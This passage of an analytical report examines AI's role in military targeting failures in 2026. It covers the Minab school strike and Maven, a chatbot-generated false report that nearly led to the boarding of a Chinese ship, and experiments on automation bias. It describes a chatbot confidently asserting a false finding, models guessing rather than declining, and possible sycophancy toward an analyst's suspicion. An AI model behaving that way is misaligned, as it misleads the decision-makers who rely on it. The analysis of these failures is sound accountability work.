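According to official figures cited by Amnesty International USA, air strikes killed at least 2,362 civilians, including 383 children, between 28 February and 7 April. If the prosecutor is right, nearly a third of those children died at the Minab school.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the official database from which American forces develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, describes the database, MIDB, as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was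 10 or 20 years old.

US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps its own list of targets for a possible war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance rather than one a drone spots during a battle. Military lawyers scrutinise that list and would have removed the school if they had known it was one. The military therefore had years to find the mistake.

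There was plenty of available evidence that the building was a school. According to Torpey, builders seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base by 2017. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

In 2019 one analyst noted that the naval facility appeared to have become a school, but the note was in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and the people who later prepared the strike never saw it. Other reviewers looked at the site several more times and left its entry in the database unchanged. In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Those reviews may have done harm, because a recent revalidation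 makes an old entry look trustworthy to anyone who cannot see what the reviewer examined.

Many accounts blame outdated imagery. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls were up and a commercial satellite had photographed the playground. If the date is right, a careful reviewer could have seen signs of a school in the old imagery. Nothing published so far shows whether nobody looked closely or whether someone did and, through confirmation bias, saw the base that the database had led them to expect.

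### What the Maven Smart System does with a list

The Maven Smart System, which let twenty people do the work of a two-thousand-person targeting cell, grew out of a project to search drone video. According to Defense One (2026), Google designed the original tool but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and the software company Palantir took over the work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Every American regional command was using Maven by March 2026, when a Pentagon memo set out plans to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

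Maven combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into a shared picture of the battlefield. Planners load possible targets, and the system can suggest which to strike and help rank them. It then identifies the unit best placed to attack each target and proposes a route and munitions, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, explained in a talk described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commander then decides whether to attack.

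Anthropic's language model, Claude, runs inside Maven. Albergotti says it scans and summarises relevant documents. The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One cautions that Claude is one part of a larger platform. Albergotti's narrower description fits Minab better, because no model had to find the compound, which was already in American files. Claude may still have helped summarise or sort candidate targets.

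According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and that Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

Such a ranking can be reasonable given the records and still lead to disaster. If the records list a building as a Revolutionary Guard naval base, the software will rank it by the military value of a naval base. Using 179 data sources does not prevent this error if only one of them records what the building is for and that one is wrong.

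CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, and notes that users can check the labels its AI produces. Those checks would probably have missed this error, because people had written the label. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

Striking faster also means that a small error rate produces more mistakes in the same period. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If, hypothetically, one entry in a thousand were as wrong as the one for Minab, the month's strikes would have included 13 such mistakes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable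 targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### The checks before the launch

Reviewers normally look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, Albergotti reports, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The comparison might have caught the mistake, but a reviewer with only the old information would have had little reason to request it.

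American procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it remains unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, cites three CNN sources who said that senior military officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's sources said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

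Time was short partly because leaders wanted an overwhelming first day. The senators point out in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. If each site took an hour to check, which is another invented figure, 25 people could have checked 1,000 targets in one working week. But the military had been cutting the staff most likely to do this work. Teams across the Pentagon that tried to reduce civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. According to Torpey, none of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

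### Who blamed whom

On 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing beside him, said the matter was under investigation. ProPublica reports that the next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video showing a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, striking next to the school. In its first assessment, the military had found the United States responsible.

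In June, Trump said of the strike that nobody had done it "on purpose". In July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might "possibly" explain it, but suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". He offered no evidence, and the military's damage assessment did not depend on images circulating in public. His remark shows that officials can use AI as an excuse regardless of the quality of AI analysis, by citing the existence of fake images to dispute real ones.

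Critics of the war suspected from the start that AI was involved. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask what part Maven and other tools had played. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* went further and asked in its subtitle whether Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped to kill the children. No published evidence connects Grok to the strike.

Former officers and officials blamed people instead. Albergotti's sources faulted the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures, and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search would have found the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining the DIA, Centcom and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images. There is a strong case that the database was at fault, but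 "human error" is too broad a description of that failure, since an analyst did spot the change. Part of the fault lies with whoever left the tools unconnected and let the replacement database fall years behind.

Albergotti quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

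If CNN's account is accurate, senior commanders bear more of the responsibility and cannot claim that the database misled them, because they knew it was unreliable and could have delayed some of the strikes. However, the account relies on a few anonymous sources, and the senators' letter does not independently confirm it, since it cites the same press reports. A general warning that much of the list was old would also not have identified this building as a school.

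### What AI is known to have done

Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had been wrong. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. The two accounts are compatible if critics were wrong that AI had misidentified the school but right to suspect that it had affected how people checked the list.

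| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI mistook the school for a base | Contradicted by the history of the database entry |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Officials involved in the investigation say so |
| Some users trusted Maven to catch old records | The same officials say so |
| Claude summarised or ranked the entry for the school | Unknown |
| AI launched the attack without human approval | No evidence |

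According to the officials, some of Maven's users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, although it is not clear why. This was an unusual automation-bias error of omission because the software was apparently not checking for these problems at all.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data. That may well be correct, but it left an important check undone, because users thought the software covered it and the company thought users did. Either the Pentagon or Palantir could have prevented this misunderstanding by telling users plainly what Maven did not check.

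After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Planners had adopted tools that sped up their work before they had this check. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's argument that AI can find such errors, but it also weakens any claim that software could not have caught the error in February.

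It is harder to judge whether the school would have escaped without Maven. A planner with a paper list might have chosen the same compound, since the entry described a military base. But staff working without Maven could not have prepared as many targets for the first day, and the compound might not have been struck before somebody looked at it again. The full investigation may show where the compound stood in the ranking. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether it was an obvious choice or was included only to meet the demand for 1,000 targets.

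### The war-crime finding

In September 2026 a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission on Iran, set up in 2022, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. AP reports that the experts considered the school building the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from a strike on the base next door.

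As in Gaza, an honest mistake about the target would probably not be a crime, so the mission had to show more serious fault. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that this failure "went beyond mere negligence", and that American forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Its reasoning depends on the disputed view that recklessness can substitute for intent.

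CNN's report of the bypassed warnings, if true, is the best available evidence of recklessness. The defence would argue that the warnings were general and that knowing a list is old is not the same as knowing it contains a school. That argument seems weak here because commanders had weeks to examine the target and a map search would have ruled it out. It would be stronger for a junior officer who received an approved list and had no access to the warnings. Command responsibility is less important here than in Gaza because the senior officers reportedly made the crucial decision themselves.

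The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious. The same experts also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people, which makes a bias toward Tehran unlikely. Their report is not legally binding. Prosecutors might eventually use it in an international court, but neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court.

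### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school, according to Torpey. Cohen reports that within a week analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard study of what a strike hit and achieved, and had concluded that the United States was responsible. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, then ordered a formal investigation under a general from outside his command. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report.

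The general submitted a version of his report in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". The 25 senators asked for the complete report, and an unclassified version for the public, by 20 July, but the Pentagon kept saying the matter was under investigation. The general was independent of Centcom but delivered his findings to it, so the command whose decisions he had examined could withhold them. In Bovens's terms, the general could question the people involved, but no outside forum had received their answers.

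By early July, the military had also not begun the third stage of its damage assessment, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They said Centcom had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, although planners still striking Iran could have learned from them. A US official responded that the formal investigation replaced the third stage and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

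CNN's sources suspect that leaders at the Pentagon and Centcom also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025. That year, the DIA's third-stage review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. If the sources are right, these leaders politicized intelligence by preventing an assessment, which leaves no altered text for an inquiry to find.

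In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would be withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Crust News, which relays Bloomberg's story, adds that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to Republican losses in those elections, O'Connor writes. Voters could therefore punish the party for the war, but they had to vote without the military's account of its deadliest known mistake. The Republican congressman Thomas Massie had mentioned the school in a resolution he filed in September to impeach Hegseth. As far as is publicly known, the findings have not been published and no one involved has been punished.

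### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The American military had made a similar mistake without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its officers had the arms agency's street address, but they estimated the location by crudely comparing house numbers on other streets and mistakenly identified the embassy as the headquarters.

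Reviewers then checked the location against databases of sites to avoid, but nobody had updated the records, which still showed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996, so the checks gave no protection. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was wrong and telephoned colleagues, but the mission went ahead. CIA Director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our workforce has been spread thin", a remark TRT World recalled after Minab. Shanahan made much the same complaint about a shortage of targeting staff 27 years later.

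President Bill Clinton apologised within days. Tenet explained the error at a public hearing in July. The United States later compensated the families and paid for the damage to the building. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident. In April 2000, eleven months after the attack, Tenet dismissed one CIA officer and reprimanded six others, but stayed in his own post.

On the same timetable, punishments for Minab would come in late January 2027, so their absence after nine months is not unusual in itself. The secrecy is more unusual, since eleven weeks after the Belgrade bombing the head of the CIA had said publicly which agency chose the target and how the checks had failed. The Clinton administration had strong reasons to repair relations with China, whereas the Trump administration was still at war with Iran, whose children had died in the strike.

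## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, bad intelligence nearly caused another violent incident between the United States and China, 27 years after the Belgrade bombing. American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The false finding came from a chatbot, whereas the error at Minab had been in the military's files for years before Maven processed it.

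### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026 in the story by Lillis and Cohen. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells it step by step. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and concluded that the cargo included components for nuclear weapons.

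The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders treated the report as accurate and started planning to intercept the ship.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a long extract from CNN's text. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of them and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was to begin, officials "dug deeper" into the report. They learned that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, then called off the boarding.

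Some retellings differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a Special Operations Command analyst, but this seems to misread CNN's sentence, which says that officials examined a report such an analyst had put together. If the analyst had caught the error, that would be some evidence that authors check their own drafts. In CNN's version, other people found it after the report had circulated.

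### What nobody has confirmed

The whole account depends on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) shows. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Many outlets have repeated the story but added almost no evidence of their own, and some details have become exaggerated. For example, Ynet attributes the description of armed personnel and aircraft to all four sources, whereas CNN attributed it to three.

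One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second phrase is a judgement about how China would have responded to a boarding. It might have led to shooting, or only to an angry protest and the release of the ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* predicted at least a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safe assumption.

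CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, which makes "entirely false" harder to interpret. Officials may have identified the cargo and found it harmless. Or they may have found only that the intelligence did not support the chatbot's conclusion, which would justify cancelling the operation but would not prove the cargo harmless. The Maritime Executive reports, without giving a source, that the ship continued on its voyage.

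It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. The reported access to classified databases suggests a government network, since a public chatbot cannot normally search them. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so the answer may matter more for secrecy than for accuracy. More seriously, the public does not know what the analyst asked, whether anyone reviewed the report before it went out, or whether the military disciplined anyone.

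### How one finding can look like two

Very few cargo ships carry nuclear weapons components, so even a fairly accurate test for them produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries such components, and that a chatbot flags 95 percent of those ships and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones for the system the analyst used.

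Out of a million ships, 100 would carry components, and the chatbot would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ships. A flagged ship would therefore have about a 1 percent chance (95 in 10,094) of carrying components. The chatbot's answer would make the suspicion almost a hundred times more likely to be true, but the suspicion would still almost certainly be false.

Suppose a second, independent test with the same accuracy examined the flagged ships. It would flag 90 of the 95 that were carrying components and only 100 of the 9,999 that were not. A ship that both tests flagged would have a 47 percent chance of carrying components, and a commander might reasonably send a boarding party at those odds.

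| | Ships with components | Ships without | Chance that a flagged ship has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ships | 100 | 999,900 | |
| After the chatbot's answer | 95 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| After a second, independent test | 90 | 100 | About 47% |
| After AI reformats the first answer | 95 | 9,999 | About 1% |

The second use of AI only reformatted the chatbot's answer as a report, so it would not have caught any false alarms. But readers assume that somebody has reviewed a finished report. A commander who thinks "the system found something, and then the analysts confirmed it" is raising his estimate that the finding is true from 1 percent to 47 percent without any new evidence. If he also counted the open sources and the intercepts as separate confirmations, he could become almost certain, since three independent tests of this quality would raise the figure to about 99 percent.

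Asking the chatbot again would not help much either, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. If a second query repeated 95 percent of the correct alarms and half of the false ones, the chance that a ship flagged twice carried components would rise only to about 2 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The analyst may have had good reason to look at this ship, and if one in 100 ships with a similar background carried components, a single positive answer would put the chance that this one did at about 49 percent. Mistakenly counting that answer again as a second confirmation would raise the chance to 99 percent. Better grounds for suspicion therefore make it more likely that a reader who counts one finding twice will feel sure enough to act.

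No source has said that a commander reasoned this way. The mistake predates chatbots. The 2002 estimate on Iraq cited several sources for a claim that came almost entirely from Curveball, though he was at least a person whom someone could, in principle, have questioned. To avoid the same mistake, the ship report would have needed to state that its main finding came from one chatbot query and that nobody had compared the answer with the manifest.

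### Why a model may answer when it does not know

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and a confident answer is often the most likely text to follow a question. Training can teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual ways of scoring models discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or wrong one, so guessing can only help their score.

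The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

This rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 60 percent and the other 5 percent. Both rates are invented. The model with the higher rate would give 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times, so more than a quarter of the answers it gave would be false. The other would give two wrong answers and decline the rest. An analyst who looked only at the number of correct answers would think the models were equally good.

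The measure fits the ship case only loosely. The firm tests how accurately models recall facts, while the analyst's chatbot had intelligence about the manifest to work from. It may have misread that material or repeated a false claim from one of its sources, instead of guessing to fill a gap. Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot, so how often it guesses is unknown. But models differ in how often they guess, and an agency can reduce the problem by choosing one that declines to answer more readily.

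The wording of the question could also have contributed. Many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, and a manifest may describe them in a few vague words. A chatbot might list a dozen possibilities if asked what a shipment of metal tubes is, but truthfully answer yes if asked whether the tubes could be part of a nuclear weapons programme. A careless summary could then present that possibility as fact. American agencies made much the same mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes without using AI. If the analyst already suspected the ship, the chatbot's sycophancy might have made its answer firmer still. Anyone with the conversation log could check whether any of this happened.

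### A Chinese ship in 1993

The United States had once before accused a Chinese ship of carrying weapons materials to the Middle East, and had been wrong. In July 1993 American officials told China that the container ship Yinhe was taking two ingredients of chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. China denied the charge and eventually agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam, where inspectors, with American experts present, found neither chemical. American officials declined to apologise, saying they had acted in good faith on several sources, all of which turned out to be wrong.

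AI alone should not be blamed for the 2026 mistake, since people produced a very similar false report in the 1993 Yinhe case without a chatbot. But the 1993 accusation reached China through diplomats, and the Chinese government had weeks to dispute it before anyone opened a container. In 2026 the Americans planned to board first. The chatbot did not make that choice, but it let one analyst produce a conclusion and a professional-looking report, apparently without needing a colleague to agree. That probably left fewer people able to object before the aircraft took off.

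### What the last check shows about human review

Officials stopped the operation, and supporters of human review can fairly count this as a success. Those officials went back to the underlying intelligence, which earlier readers apparently lacked or did not use. Anyone who read only the report saw a clear, well-formatted statement and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

CNN's article does not make clear why officials re-examined the report. If American forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the military has a safeguard that worked, although dangerously late. If one officer happened to feel uneasy, it was luck that the ship was not boarded. The article indicates that officials discovered the use of AI while examining the report, so they probably had not known about it beforehand. A front-page label disclosing the use of AI might have prompted the same questions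 before the forces moved.

The circumstances also favoured a careful check, because officials had only one ship to consider and a mistake could have meant fighting a nuclear-armed power. Commanders who reliably examine a report about a Chinese vessel may not give the same attention to the six-hundredth building on a list of targets in Iran. Unlike a missile, a boarding party can also turn back, or open a container and discover the mistake.

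Near misses are weak evidence about how often review works, because a false report that nobody catches may never become known as false. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, but not how many or how far they got. They also said that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when selecting targets. Schuler adds that organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

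Adding reviewers would help only if they worked independently. If three people each miss one false report in five, and each goes back to the evidence, fewer than one false report in 100 will get past all three. If the second and third sign because the first has signed, one in five will get through. Counting their signatures as separate checks is the same error as counting a reformatted answer as a second test. The first reviewer may not check carefully either. Defense One (2026) cites researchers at the Wharton business school who found that people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results.

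The analyst is the easiest person to hold responsible and deserves a good part of the blame. The analyst had information about the ship's manifest and should have read the manifest before sending out a claim about nuclear weapons. Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because the analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer but chose to rely on it. But by Thompson's standard, any officials who gave analysts chatbots without requiring source checks share the blame. If the military punished only the analyst, the next one would still have the same tools and instructions.

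### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask for an investigation. They were Mark Warner of the Intelligence Committee, Jack Reed of the Armed Services Committee and Chris Coons of the subcommittee that handles defence spending. *Demokrat Senatörlerden Yapay Zeka Hatalarına Soruşturma Çağrısı* (Kalaycı, 2026) reported their request on 19 September, the day after CNN's story.

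IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal investigators, to have unrestricted access to the evidence on the ship and the Minab strike. They also asked whether the military had concealed other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting, and called for greater public disclosure of the findings. They blamed a preference for speed over governance, citing the Pentagon's AI strategy and the administration's revocation of National Security Memorandum 25.

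The senators' letter relies on press reports, so it does not corroborate CNN's account. It also goes too far in saying that strong standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could achieve that, just as none could eliminate errors by its staff. A requirement to attach the evidence for every factual claim would be easier to meet and enforce. The senators also raised the Pentagon's dispute with an AI company that had resisted the use of its products in fully autonomous lethal operations. That is a separate problem, because people were making the decisions in both incidents the senators wanted investigated.

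As members of the minority party, the three could ask questions but could not issue subpoenas on their own. When IANS covered the letter on 22 September, it reported no reply from Hegseth or Clayton and no decision by an inspector general to investigate. An inspector general with full access could establish most of what is missing from CNN's account if the military has kept the analyst's conversation with the chatbot, the drafts and the list of people who received the report.

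Congress has also considered more general oversight. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would require the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. These measures might produce better information about how often a model's answers are guesses, but they would not require analysts to read a ship's manifest.

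In 2022, the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee responsible use of AI. Government auditors found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, shortly before the false report circulated (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

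## Experiments on whether people defer to machine analysis, and whether models defer to people

The analyst who reported nuclear parts on a Chinese ship trusted a chatbot's answer, and the officials who cancelled the boarding checked it. One incident cannot show how often people do either. Experimenters can measure this because they know the right answer, decide when the machine's advice is wrong, and compare people who receive the advice with people who do not. Researchers test language models in a similar way, by changing a few words in a question and recording how much the answer changes.

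### Soldiers using AI for analysis and targeting

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers half an hour to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. All had the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers had a tool based on a language model that answered questions, cited its sources and summarised articles. The other 15 had a keyword search. Seven experienced military analysts, working without a time limit, set the marking standard. The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the others, and their probability estimates were somewhat closer to the experts'.

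Most of the advantage came from questions with short factual answers. The two groups did not differ reliably on questions that required an argument or a judgement between unclear accounts. Finished intelligence assessments consist largely of such judgements, so the result is less encouraging for intelligence agencies. The sample was small, and one author worked for an AI company.

Nitzl and colleagues measured how well people performed, and did not plant false answers to see who would accept them. But three soldiers said they had avoided a feature that labelled names in the text because it made mistakes such as tagging people as places. Anyone can see that kind of mistake on the page, unlike a false statement about a ship's cargo, which looks the same as a true one.

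A much larger experiment found that soldiers tended to reject AI advice. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of the study, which tested a close replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

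This seems to contradict the Israeli officers who said they approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds. But some of the measured aversion could be moral reluctance, since a soldier who refuses a strike that would kill many civilians may still believe that the software has found the right man. The officers in Gaza also described superiors who demanded more targets and told them they did not need to check, which is pressure that volunteers in an experiment don't face.

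### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias more directly in May 2025, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and used three features, such as the shape of the tail, to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

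In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those percentages understate how often wrong advice misled both groups, because they also count trials in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

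Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is doubtful, because the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so rejecting it in 45 percent of all trials would mean ignoring correct advice about nine times in ten. The paper says it counted only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 percent of them, would produce about 1,580 trials in total, and the analysis contains 1,592. It therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The experiment gives good evidence that cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but weak evidence about how often either group rejected good advice.

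The reason for the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it comes from military education and training in AI. Cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model that compared the two groups, AI background made no significant difference to the risk of being misled. General military training, how cadets are selected, or the three years between the surveys could explain the gap instead. Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

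### A little knowledge of AI

The 2022 data came from a larger experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It tested 9,000 adults in the same nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and remains one of the largest tests of automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their identification of an aircraft after receiving AI advice, and whether this depended on what they already knew about AI.

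They expected people with no background in AI to distrust it and people with a little to trust it too much, because they had learned what AI can do but not how it fails. People with a strong background should fall somewhere in between. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger had described a similar pattern of overconfidence among beginners. The results followed the predicted curve:

| Measure of AI background | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
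|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

This evidence suggests that a one-hour introduction to chatbots could move some of an agency's staff from too little trust to too much. But the differences are modest, and the right-hand column is the least certain. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, and about three-quarters scored in the bottom third of the combined scale, so the figures for experts come mostly from a curve fitted to non-experts. Switching was also not always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

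Whether respondents deferred more to a person or a machine depended on how Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser. Respondents switched most often for a human analyst when told the adviser was extensively tested and trained, but more often for an algorithm when told the adviser was still in training. They apparently expected an unfinished program to be better than a novice analyst.

### What makes people check

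Time pressure probably increases deference, although these experiments do not isolate its effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people were 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice, but those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. More time would not help someone who cannot see the feature that matters, or an analyst who has only a summary.

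Warnings about a system's reliability affected cadets more than the public. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. For the comparable members of the public, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good judgement, which is fair given what the cadets had been told. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Paying attention to such labels therefore protects people only to the extent that the labels are accurate. Even an accurate label about a system's general record doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

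Explanations can help or harm people's decisions. They made the Israeli soldiers less likely to reject recommendations, which is useful only if the recommendations are good. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that very simple or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users check the output independently.

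One way to reduce reliance on wrong machine advice is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other obstacles in 2021 with 199 people who chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also answered before they received advice, so their experiments may understate deference in offices where the machine's draft comes first.

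The best-known experiments on making people justify their performance are more than 25 years old. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid that was usually right. In their 1999 study, students with the aid missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed almost none. In their 2000 study, they told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have this benefit.

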